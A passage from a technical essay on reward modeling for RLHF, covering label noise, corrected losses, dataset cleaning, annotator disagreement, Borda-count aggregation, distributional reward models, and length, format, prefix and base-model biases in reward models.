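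Over-reliance also turns separate mistakes into shared ones, because every annotator sees the same bad advice. Suppose that five annotators, each right 70% of the time with independent mistakes, get help from a model that judges 90% of pairs correctly. With its help, each annotator is right 85% of the time when the model is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong. The accuracy of their majority vote rises from 84% to 92% overall, but falls from 84% to 41% on the pairs that the model gets wrong. If the policy learns to produce the kind of answers that the model misjudges, those pairs will become more common and the average gain will shrink.

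*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests collecting human and AI labels separately and combining them afterwards as another way to use their different strengths. Annotators who haven't seen the model's verdict can't defer to it, and developers can more thoroughly check the pairs on which the human and AI labels differ. If a wrong answer persuades both the annotator and the model, their labels will agree, and finding the error takes outside evidence such as a fact check.

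## Reward models trained on flawed labels

Collecting outside evidence for every pair costs too much, so developers train reward models on labels that contain undetected errors. Some of these errors come from annotators with no stable preference, and others come from annotators who consistently chose the worse answer. The harm depends on how many errors there are, but more on whether they follow a pattern.

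### Random flips and one-sided errors

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers answer A to answer B, and some accident, such as a slip of the mouse, reverses each label with probability ε. A label can then favour A for two reasons. Either the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. The new share of labels for A is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

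Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). While ε is below one half, A keeps its majority, but the majority shrinks. At exactly one half every pair splits evenly and the labels contain no information. The Bradley–Terry gap, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), shrinks too. With ε = 0.2:

| Annotators who prefer A | Reward gap | Labels for A after flips | Reward gap after flips |
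|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Flips compress the large gaps most. An answer that 99% of annotators prefer ends up only slightly further ahead than one that 90% prefer.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so with enough labels it should choose much the same answers as it would without flipped labels. Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between scores, but halving all of them has the same effect as doubling the penalty β, which developers tune anyway. The main drawback is the need for more labels. If 60% of annotators prefer A, about 65 labels give a 95% chance that the majority favours A. If 20% of labels are flipped, it takes about 185. The number needed grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, so a flip rate of 40% requires 25 times as many labels as no flipping.

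Clear preferences also help in theory. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on the reward lost by always picking the answer that the reward model scores highest. The loss is at most proportional to D^(1/(3 − 2α)), where D is the reward model's squared error. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is higher when fewer prompts have a best answer that barely wins. With no assumption about how often this happens (α = 0), reducing D by a factor of 1,000 lowers the limit by a factor of only 10. As α approaches 1, the same reduction lowers the limit by a factor of nearly 1,000.

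Systematic label error can reverse the majority preference between two answers, which random flips at a rate below one half cannot do. Suppose 60% of annotators would choose the better of two answers, but 30% of those votes go to the worse answer whenever it is longer. The better answer's share then falls to 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, and its log-odds of being chosen fall from 0.41 to −0.32. Any better answer with less than 71% support loses its majority when the worse answer is longer. If that happens in half of such pairs, only 9% of all labels have changed. Random flips at the same rate would have left the better answer with 58%.

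### Flipping labels on purpose

To measure the damage from random label errors, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons after randomly reversing 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. At each rate, he did five training runs with DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and three with Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters). He tested every model on the same 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

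DeBERTa's pairwise accuracy fell by 0.9 points when 10% of labels were flipped, by 2.5 at 20%, by 4.5 at 30% and by 17.4 at 50%, where it reached chance. The average reward margin shrank much faster. According to fitted curves, it halved at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Wu concludes that pairwise accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, barely falls even when corruption destroys much of the reward signal.

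This goes too far in two respects. As the calculation above shows, a smaller margin does little harm by itself if the order stays the same. The fall in accuracy is also larger than it looks, because the clean model was only about 17 points above chance and losing 4.5 points removes about a quarter of that lead.

The test labels also contain errors, so the test understates how much accuracy the reward model loses. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers 63% of the time. If both groups made mistakes equally often and independently, each was wrong on about 24% of pairs. By the flip formula, a reward model that ranks 83% of pairs correctly would then score only 67% on the test, and the test would show only about half of any real loss in accuracy. The real loss at a flip rate of 30% would be nearly 9 points. Wu puts the existing noise lower, at 10% to 15%, in which case the test would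 understate the loss by less.

Many rankings can also change while accuracy stays nearly the same. At a flip rate of 10%, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

Gemma's figure of 33% is puzzling, because if a reward model matched the shares of labels exactly, any gap would halve at a flip rate of 25% or less. The curve is based on five flip rates with three runs each, so it is weak evidence that larger models tolerate more noise.

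The reward models also came to favour longer answers. The ordinary correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. Wu emphasises a rise to 0.39 at 50%, but that figure is a rank correlation and isn't directly comparable with the 0.16. It does mean that a model trained on random labels still tended to score longer answers higher.

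Wu also tested whether it matters which pairs are mislabeled, by reversing either the 30% with the largest reward margins or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the large-margin pairs left the signal largely intact, and DeBERTa ranked 23% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal and raised that share to 40%, close to the 44% with completely random labels.

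If this result holds, it is a problem for developers, because annotators are most likely to disagree about close pairs. It is also surprising, because the cross-entropy loss produces the largest gradients where a label contradicts the scores, so reversed labels on clear pairs should have the most effect. Wu doesn't specify which model's margins determined what counted as close. It would be worth repeating the experiment with pairs sorted by how many annotators prefer each answer.

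### Choosing answers with a damaged reward model

Wu next used the reward models to select answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The clean reward model served as the gold reward model. Selecting with clean labels raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% it was effectively zero, so selection did no better than picking at random.

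The gold reward model was trained on the same dataset as the models it was used to evaluate, but without the added label flips. It therefore shares any error already in Anthropic's labels, including any preference for long answers. The experiment measures how far flips move a reward model from the one the original labels would have produced, but it can't show how much worse the selected answers were for a user.

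Every reward model's own score for its chosen answer rose with N, even after training on random labels. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, but it would happen with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of two. Developers therefore can't use a rising proxy reward as evidence that selection is working.

Statistical tests can detect the corruption when a clean model is available for comparison. A test comparing one corrupted model with one clean model detected a flip rate of 10% in 64% of cases and a flip rate of 20% every time. Developers rarely have a clean model, because if they had one, they would have used its labels.

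### Redrawing labels instead of reversing them

A second experiment appears to show greater tolerance of corrupted labels, partly because its measure of corruption is different. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2's seven-level preferences, which run from −3 to 3. Their loss function learns how large a reward gap corresponds to each level. They corrupted labels by replacing each with a random draw from all seven levels, of which three favour the same answer as before, three favour the other, and one is a tie.

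Redrawing a share c of labels at random multiplies each majority's margin by 1 − c, while reversing a share ε multiplies it by 1 − 2ε, so redrawing a label does about half as much damage as reversing it. The table converts one measure into the other. RewardBench and RM-Bench are public tests of whether a reward model scores the better answer higher.

| Labels redrawn | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
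|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With 25% corruption, the reward model matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance matches the baseline. The drop may be partly chance, since other runs that should have differed little varied almost as much.

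Those other runs tested what Afsharrad and colleagues call systematic shift noise, which moved labels one level up or down. The RewardBench score stayed at 84.6% even when they moved every label. But a shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The direction of each shift was also random, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when annotators consistently favour longer or more confident answers.

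The two experiments roughly agree once their percentages are made comparable. Reward models keep most of their accuracy when up to about a quarter of labels are randomly reversed, then lose the rest quickly as that share approaches one half.

### How many labels are wrong

It is hard to tell whether real datasets come close to those levels when the correct labels aren't known. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

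| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The 39% for Anthropic's data probably doesn't mean that 39% of the comparisons are wrong. The analysis covered 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so it apparently treated each answer separately as good or bad. A mediocre answer that beat a terrible one would count as good, and an excellent answer that narrowly lost would count as bad. Cleanlab could reasonably flag both labels even though the annotators made no mistake.

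Wu's results support the same conclusion. If 39% of the comparisons were randomly reversed, even a perfect reward model could match only 61% of the test labels, but his clean model matched about 67%.

Cleanlab can give a low estimate of label errors even when the labels are bad, because it looks for labels that don't fit the pattern of the others. If annotators reliably preferred longer answers, a model trained on their labels would learn to predict those choices, and Cleanlab would probably flag few of them. Its estimates are therefore more informative about random label noise than about systematic label error.

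Software can also introduce errors after answers have been judged. UltraFeedback is a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, and developers turn the ratings into preferences. Wu reports that a scoring bug went unnoticed for months until somebody inspected the data by hand, and that correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. He cites no source for this, and a changed preference may not have been a serious error where the two ratings were close. Still, it makes sense to check the code that produces labels before blaming the rater.

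### Correcting for noise during training

If developers know the flip rate, they can build it into the loss. Writing Δ for the reward margin, the corrected loss for one label is

loss = −log[(1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ)]

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing that label after random flips. If 74% of labels favour A and ε is 0.2, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20, which is the gap before the flips. Christiano and colleagues assume that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which gives the same correction with ε = 0.05, since half of the random answers are correct by chance.

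The correction also limits the influence of any one label. The ordinary loss grows without bound as the scores contradict a label more strongly, but the corrected loss with ε = 0.2 never exceeds 1.61.

A wrong estimate of the flip rate ε can do harm. Suppose developers assume that 20% of labels are flipped when none are, and 90% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The corrected formula can't predict more than 80% of labels for A, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers' rewards without ever matching the data. A single rate is also unsuited to systematic errors, because their frequency depends on the answers.

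Pan and colleagues tested 15 existing methods for handling noisy labels and one of their own. They converted ratings of individual answers into "good" or "bad" labels, then flipped 20% of the training labels at random and left the test labels unchanged. They used each method to train a small network on top of the same frozen language model. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the test labels explained by the network's scores.

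| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Loss corrected for a known kind of noise | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Best existing method | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for answers that are similar in meaning. Matching label i to prediction j has the cost

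C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

where z_i and z_j are numerical representations of the two answers, r_i is the label, r̂_j is the prediction, and ℓ measures how far they disagree. The algorithm finds the cheapest way to match labels with predictions and is allowed to leave some labels out. If Cleanlab estimates that 20% are wrong, it omits the 20% that are most expensive to match.

The R² figures probably exaggerate how much the correction improves ranking. An uncorrected model that fitted the noise perfectly would score a certainly good answer 0.8 instead of 1 and a certainly bad one 0.2 instead of 0. It would rank the answers perfectly, yet its average squared error would be 0.04. The largest improvement in squared error over the uncorrected model was 0.032, on PKU-SafeRLHF, and much of that could come from undoing the compression of the scores. When Pan and colleagues trained two language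 models with the corrected rewards, the share of safe answers on three tests was 1 to 5 percentage points higher than with the uncorrected reward model.

The SelectiveRM paper acknowledges that the method depends on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones. Like majority voting, it can discard a correct label when most annotators share a mistake.

Methods that weight annotators by reliability face the same problem. Suppose four annotators judge independently, one of them right 90% of the time and the other three 60% of the time. If the first chooses A and the other three choose B, the first annotator's choice gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, while the other three together give about 3.4 to 1 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) for B, so the evidence still favours A. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each annotator's reliability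 from the labels, infer the most likely correct choice and give more weight to pairs with a strong consensus. They report better results than common training methods.

If none of the items have known answers, researchers have to estimate each annotator's reliability from agreement with the others. Annotators who share a mistake will then look more reliable than one who checked the facts.

### Correcting the labels

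The strongest evidence that better labels make better reward models comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025). It collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, kept 26 million after checking them, and then trained reward models of up to 8 billion parameters without changing the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

The first stage of checking covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People verified a small set of labels, using search engines for facts and running code where necessary. Language models labelled a larger set, and the researchers trained a reward model on it, then used the human labels to find its mistakes. To focus the next round on similar pairs, they retrieved eight for each pair the reward model got wrong. For each pair it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence increased. Language models then labelled the new pairs, given similar human-verified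 examples.

People did no further labelling for the remaining millions of pairs. The researchers trained a second reward model only on human-verified pairs, and kept an existing label if it agreed with that model and with either the first reward model or the language models. They also tried reversing labels that failed this check instead of discarding them.

In an early version of the project, the researchers compared reward models trained on different treatments of the same pool. The scores are averages over public tests after the eighth round:

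| Treatment of the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels reversed | 83.0 |

The last row uses many of the same pairs as the first, with different labels. The comparison is therefore close to a test of changing only the labels, and the 10.8-point difference is good evidence that wrong labels were making the reward models worse. Filtering also changes the mix of prompts, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

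Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs did not improve on the model the researchers started from, while 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. If the errors had been purely random, so many extra pairs should have brought some improvement. The lack of improvement suggests that the errors follow patterns, or that the added pairs had little to do with what the benchmarks test.

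Human involvement was not enough by itself. In a smaller comparison, the researchers varied what annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, plus guidance on what to look for in that pair | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, AI assistants and other tools | 3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different subset of the data under each condition, and the subsets themselves differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. Many preference datasets are made as in the first row. People seem to have improved the labels mainly when they could look things up.

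Liu and colleagues also had people check samples of the automatic decisions. People agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. When two older reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%. The developers ran all of these tests themselves, and any error that the human annotators shared with the procedure would have counted as agreement.

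Whether a label is good also depends on what it is used for. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on public datasets one at a time, and the model trained on 100,000 votes from Arena users best predicted general human preferences, at 69.4%. But it averaged only 61.7 across all seven benchmarks, compared with 69.4 for the dataset with the highest average, because most of the other benchmarks test things such as factual correctness, safety and resistance to being swayed by style.

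## Reward models that fail on sound labels

Correct labels don't guarantee a correct reward model, even though Liu and colleagues improved theirs mainly by correcting labels. Suppose every annotator has enough time, information and expertise, and every label records what that person wants. The reward model can still fail because one score per answer can't represent the conflicting preferences of different people. It can also learn a feature that merely accompanies good answers, such as length, or inherit biases from the language model it started from. More labels help with only some of these problems.

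### One score for different people

Casper and colleagues use two types of answer to illustrate a limit of comparisons. Type A is always worth 1 to the person judging it. Type B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward 0.41 higher than B's, although B is worth 4 on average. If the policy starts out giving each type half the time, its answers are worth 2.5 on average. With β = 0.25, the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives A 84% of the time, which lowers the average to 1.5.

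Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not by how much, so more labels would only confirm A's lead. The labels would be the same whether B were worth 1,000 or only 2 in those 40% of cases, although at 2 its average would fall to 0.8 and A would be the better choice.

In the original example, evaluators overlook B's value in 60% of cases. If B is worth 10 in those cases too, the labels are wrong and the data is at fault. If B is worth nothing to those evaluators, each label is correct, and the failure occurs when the reward model combines them.

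Suppose the people who value B are beginners and the rest are experts. A reward model given the user's level could score B higher for beginners and A higher for experts, so everyone would get the better answer for them. This requires only a record of who made each label. But if everyone has to get the same answer, the developers need to know how much each group gains from its preferred answer, which a reward model can't learn from comparisons alone. Annotators could give numerical scores instead, though Casper and colleagues warn that these take more effort and are often poorly calibrated.

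### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or passing mood. In the paper's example, the developers of a chatbot that helps students apply to college ask users which answers they prefer. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give information about the grant a low score. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the few who need the grant.

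Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally many for every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. At the lowest loss, each answer's predicted win probabilities add up to the same total as its win shares in the labels, apart from a small correction if training penalises large scores. An answer that wins more comparisons overall therefore gets a higher score.

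This can produce a ranking that neither the majority nor the average supports. In the following invented example, 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 0.31 |
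| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | −1.24 |

A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each alternative. But B gets the highest score because annotators always prefer it to C. The fitted scores imply that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, when only 40% would. By the substitution test, this is a fault in the reward model, since an ideal one would predict the choices correctly. If the developers had not collected labels on C, A would have scored higher than B, so labels on additional answers can make the ranking worse.

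The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who want A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average share drops to 40% and A wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that hidden context does no harm if it varies every answer's value independently and in the same way, as a random mood might, because the ranking then matches average value. But they showed that no method can recover the ranking by average value in every case, even from unlimited comparisons. Casper and colleagues' example shows why, since the labels are the same whether B is worth 10 or 2, but the correct rankings are opposite.

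The average may be the wrong target, because it gives a lot of weight to people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to such people could be dangerous. Developers who train on comparisons are using the Borda count, knowingly or not. This voting rule gives people with extreme preferences less weight, which is bad for the students who need a grant but may be good if a small group badly wants harmful answers.

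### Disagreement in real datasets

The theory matters in practice only if annotators often want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets usually published with only combined labels. Four annotators had judged each pair in MultiPref, and three to five had judged each in HelpSteer2. Annotators favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference.

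The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by likely cause. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
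| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer should be | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their classification relies on judgement, and when three of them labelled the same examples separately, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6). They also inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. If one answer was long and the other short, for example, they might have attributed the disagreement to length when one of the annotators had been careless.

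The experiments with reward models don't depend on this classification. In principle, a Bradley–Terry model can represent an evenly divided pair by giving both answers the same score. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new examples. The gaps between the two answers' scores were similar on divided pairs and on pairs where annotators agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice didn't solve the problem. It made the reward model less confident on agreed pairs too, lowering the average probability it gave the higher-scoring answer from 79% to 67% on MultiPref. With only a few labels per pair, the model probably learned that people often disagree but not which pairs they disagree about.

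Even when a reward model is right to score two answers equally, the tie could mean either that users don't care which one they get or that half strongly want one and half strongly want the other. A developer can ignore the choice in the first case but should probably ask the user in the second.

### Scores with a spread

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of scores. In the simplest version, the output is a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

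P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns any number into a probability, much as the logistic function does. A large σ means that the answer's value depends on something the model can't see. It doesn't shrink to zero with more labels, because it measures differences between people or situations, not uncertainty from a lack of data.

Zhang and colleagues extended this method to use ties and the strength of each preference. They then measured how well each reward model detected pairs that strongly divided annotators. The detection score is the chance that the model rates a random pair of this kind as more divisive than a random pair that annotators agreed on, so guessing gives 0.50.

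| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probabilities for ratings from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The distributional models detect disagreement with little loss of accuracy, but their detection is unreliable. A detection score of 0.65 means that they order more than a third of such comparisons incorrectly.

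Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a use for the spread. Anthropic had asked annotators to pick the more helpful answer in one part of its dataset and the more harmless one in another. When developers combine the parts, the reward model's input doesn't include the criterion the annotator used. They trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each test pair had a safe answer and a harmful one.

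| Reward model | Training labels | Scores the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, using its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using a pessimistic score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the 1st percentile of the distribution. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, because it is helpful but unsafe, and a refusal has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its pessimistic score is −1.3, compared with 0.1 for the refusal.

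The distributional model did worse than the single score until the researchers used its spread pessimistically. They tested only how the reward models ranked answers and didn't train a policy. An easier solution exists in this case. Anthropic recorded which question each annotator was answering, so developers can train two reward models, one for each question, and decide how to weigh them. The distributional model is more useful when nobody recorded the context.

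Pessimism is also the wrong response to some disagreements. Information about the Pell Grant is very valuable to some students and a nuisance to others, so its scores vary widely and its pessimistic score is low. A pessimistic reward model could therefore suppress it even more than an ordinary one would.

### When disagreement is noise

Disagreement between annotators is noise if they would choose differently on another day for no good reason, and information if each would stand by their choice and the choices follow from something about them, the prompt or the answers. Having annotators label some pairs twice shows which it is. Suppose two annotators agree with each other on 70% of pairs. If each also agrees with their own earlier labels on only 70%, there is no sign that they want different things. If each repeats 95% of their labels, most of the disagreement reflects stable differences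 between them.

Zhang and colleagues had no such repeats, and some disagreement appears to depend on how the developer asks for judgments. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same annotators judge the same answers from Anthropic's dataset in two formats, rating each answer separately and comparing two answers. Overall agreement was similar, but the annotators disagreed about different items. Only about 25% of the items with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other. Chance alone would produce an overlap of somewhat more than 10%, so a few items seem to divide people in either format. For most items, a disagreement in a single round of labelling is weak evidence of a lasting difference in values.

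Averaging over more labels is the right remedy for disagreement among labelers only when the disagreement is noise. Stable disagreement can come from false beliefs as well as from different values. If people read an ambiguous prompt differently, the policy could ask the user what they meant. The case for a reward model that takes the user into account is clearest when people differ in their taste for length or format.

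### Correct labels, wrong feature

Even if everyone wants the same thing, a reward model can learn the wrong reason for their choices. Casper and colleagues point out that many reward functions can fit the same labels, even with unlimited data. Some of these differ only by a constant, which is harmless, but others rank new answers differently.

Suppose that a reward model uses two features of an answer, whether it is correct and whether it is long:

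r = a · correct + b · long

Suppose a reward model adds a to an answer's score if the answer is correct and b if it is long. In every labelled pair, one answer is correct and long, the other is wrong and short, and annotators choose the correct one 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that rate corresponds to a score difference of about 1, so the labels determine only that a + b is about 1. A reward model that rewards only correctness (a = 1, b = 0) fits the labels as well as one that rewards only length (a = 0, b = 1). On a new pair where the wrong answer is longer, the first model scores the correct answer 1 point above the wrong one, and the second scores it 1 point below.

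A million more pairs of the same kind would leave a and b just as uncertain, but a few pairs in which the correct answer is shorter would resolve the uncertainty. In real datasets the features don't coincide perfectly, so the labels contain some information about each, but separating them can take many examples.

### Length, lists and jargon

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested which features reward models rely on by changing one feature of an answer at a time. A language model rewrote answers to be longer, vaguer, full of jargon, formatted as a list, or more eager to agree with the user. It then rewrote the new versions to remove the added feature, so that both answers in each pair carried any side effects of rewriting. The study used 100 such pairs for each feature and took the majority view of three human judges. It tested four reward models and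 three commercial chatbots acting as judges.

The models favoured the list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists. The human judges usually liked the lists too, so a strong preference for a feature is not necessarily an error.

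All four reward models were trained on the same public preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues could look for the biases in the labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer had the feature, the labels favoured the list 65.5% of the time and the answer with jargon 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, human judges mildly disliked the added features on average, while a strong reward model scored them higher. The average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for the human judges and +0.36 for the reward model.

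The comparison suggests that the labels were sound and the reward models generalized wrongly from them. Answers with more jargon may have won slightly more often in the training data because they also contained more expertise. When the rewriting added jargon without expertise, the human judges did not prefer the result, but the reward models still scored it higher. However, the judges had not labelled the training data, and the annotators who had may have liked jargon itself. In that case the reward models learned what the labels contained, and the fault lies in the data.

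The size of the bias is also hard to judge from how often a reward model favours one version. If the version with jargon wins 54.4% of labelled comparisons, the matching reward gap is only 0.18. But a reward model that learned this gap exactly, without exaggerating it, would score the version with jargon higher in 100% of otherwise equal pairs. Best-of-N would then pick that version every time, while reinforcement learning with a high β would hardly change how often the policy uses jargon.

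To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature always lost, and trained the reward models further. The average difference between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The two can disagree on individual pairs even when their overall rates match, because a reward model may favour lists exactly as often as people do, but for different questions. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

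This supports the idea that labels help most when they separate features that usually occur together. But the method assumes that developers know which features to separate and that the exaggerated version is always worse. If readers are right to want installation steps as a list, training the reward model to reject lists will make it underrate them instead of overrating them.

### Opening words

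A few words at the start of an answer can also change its score. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from a Reddit forum for legal advice, then added sentences such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the beginning of answers. The reward model built on Llama 2 7B scored an answer beginning "I am a woman" higher than the same answer beginning "I am a man" about 90% of the time.

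As with jargon, this could reflect a tiny but consistent difference in score. Kumar and colleagues therefore also added the sentences to pairs in which one answer had received more votes than the other. Without the added sentences, the reward model ranked 79% of pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell by 9 points when the better answer began "I am a man." and the worse one "I am a woman.", and rose by 6 points when the researchers swapped the sentences. When only the worse answer was given a sentence, "I am a woman.", accuracy fell by 18 points. The bias was therefore large enough to outweigh real differences in quality on many pairs.

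Kumar and colleagues found the bias with all seven base models they tried on this dataset, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters. They take this as a sign that the reward models learned the bias from the preference data. That is plausible, since people who mention their own situation may give better legal advice, but the base models were also all trained on large amounts of human text and could have picked up the bias there. The added sentences are unnatural, and they present them as a diagnostic tool, not as typical answers. They report that adding modified examples to the training data reduced the effect.

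### Values inherited from the base model

Wu's reward models still tended to score longer answers higher after training on completely random labels, so some leanings can't come from the labels. The obvious other source is the language model that developers turn into a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by comparing reward models built on Meta's Llama language models with others built on Google's openly released Gemma models.

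Their method builds on earlier work by several of the same researchers. They ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as the answer, so they don't have to guess which answers are worth testing. They compare rankings rather than raw scores because different reward models use different scales. In the earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

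To test whether the pattern was general, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring a whole vocabulary for every version would have taken a lot of compute, so they scored only words from lists that psychologists had compiled. One list contains words for agency, or individual goals, such as "success", and words for communion, or relationships, such as "friends". They compared four Gemma-based and six Llama-based reward models that ranked well on RewardBench.

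When ranking words as the best thing, Llama-based reward models placed agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the models' shared vocabulary, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. However, the models also differed in training data and size. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

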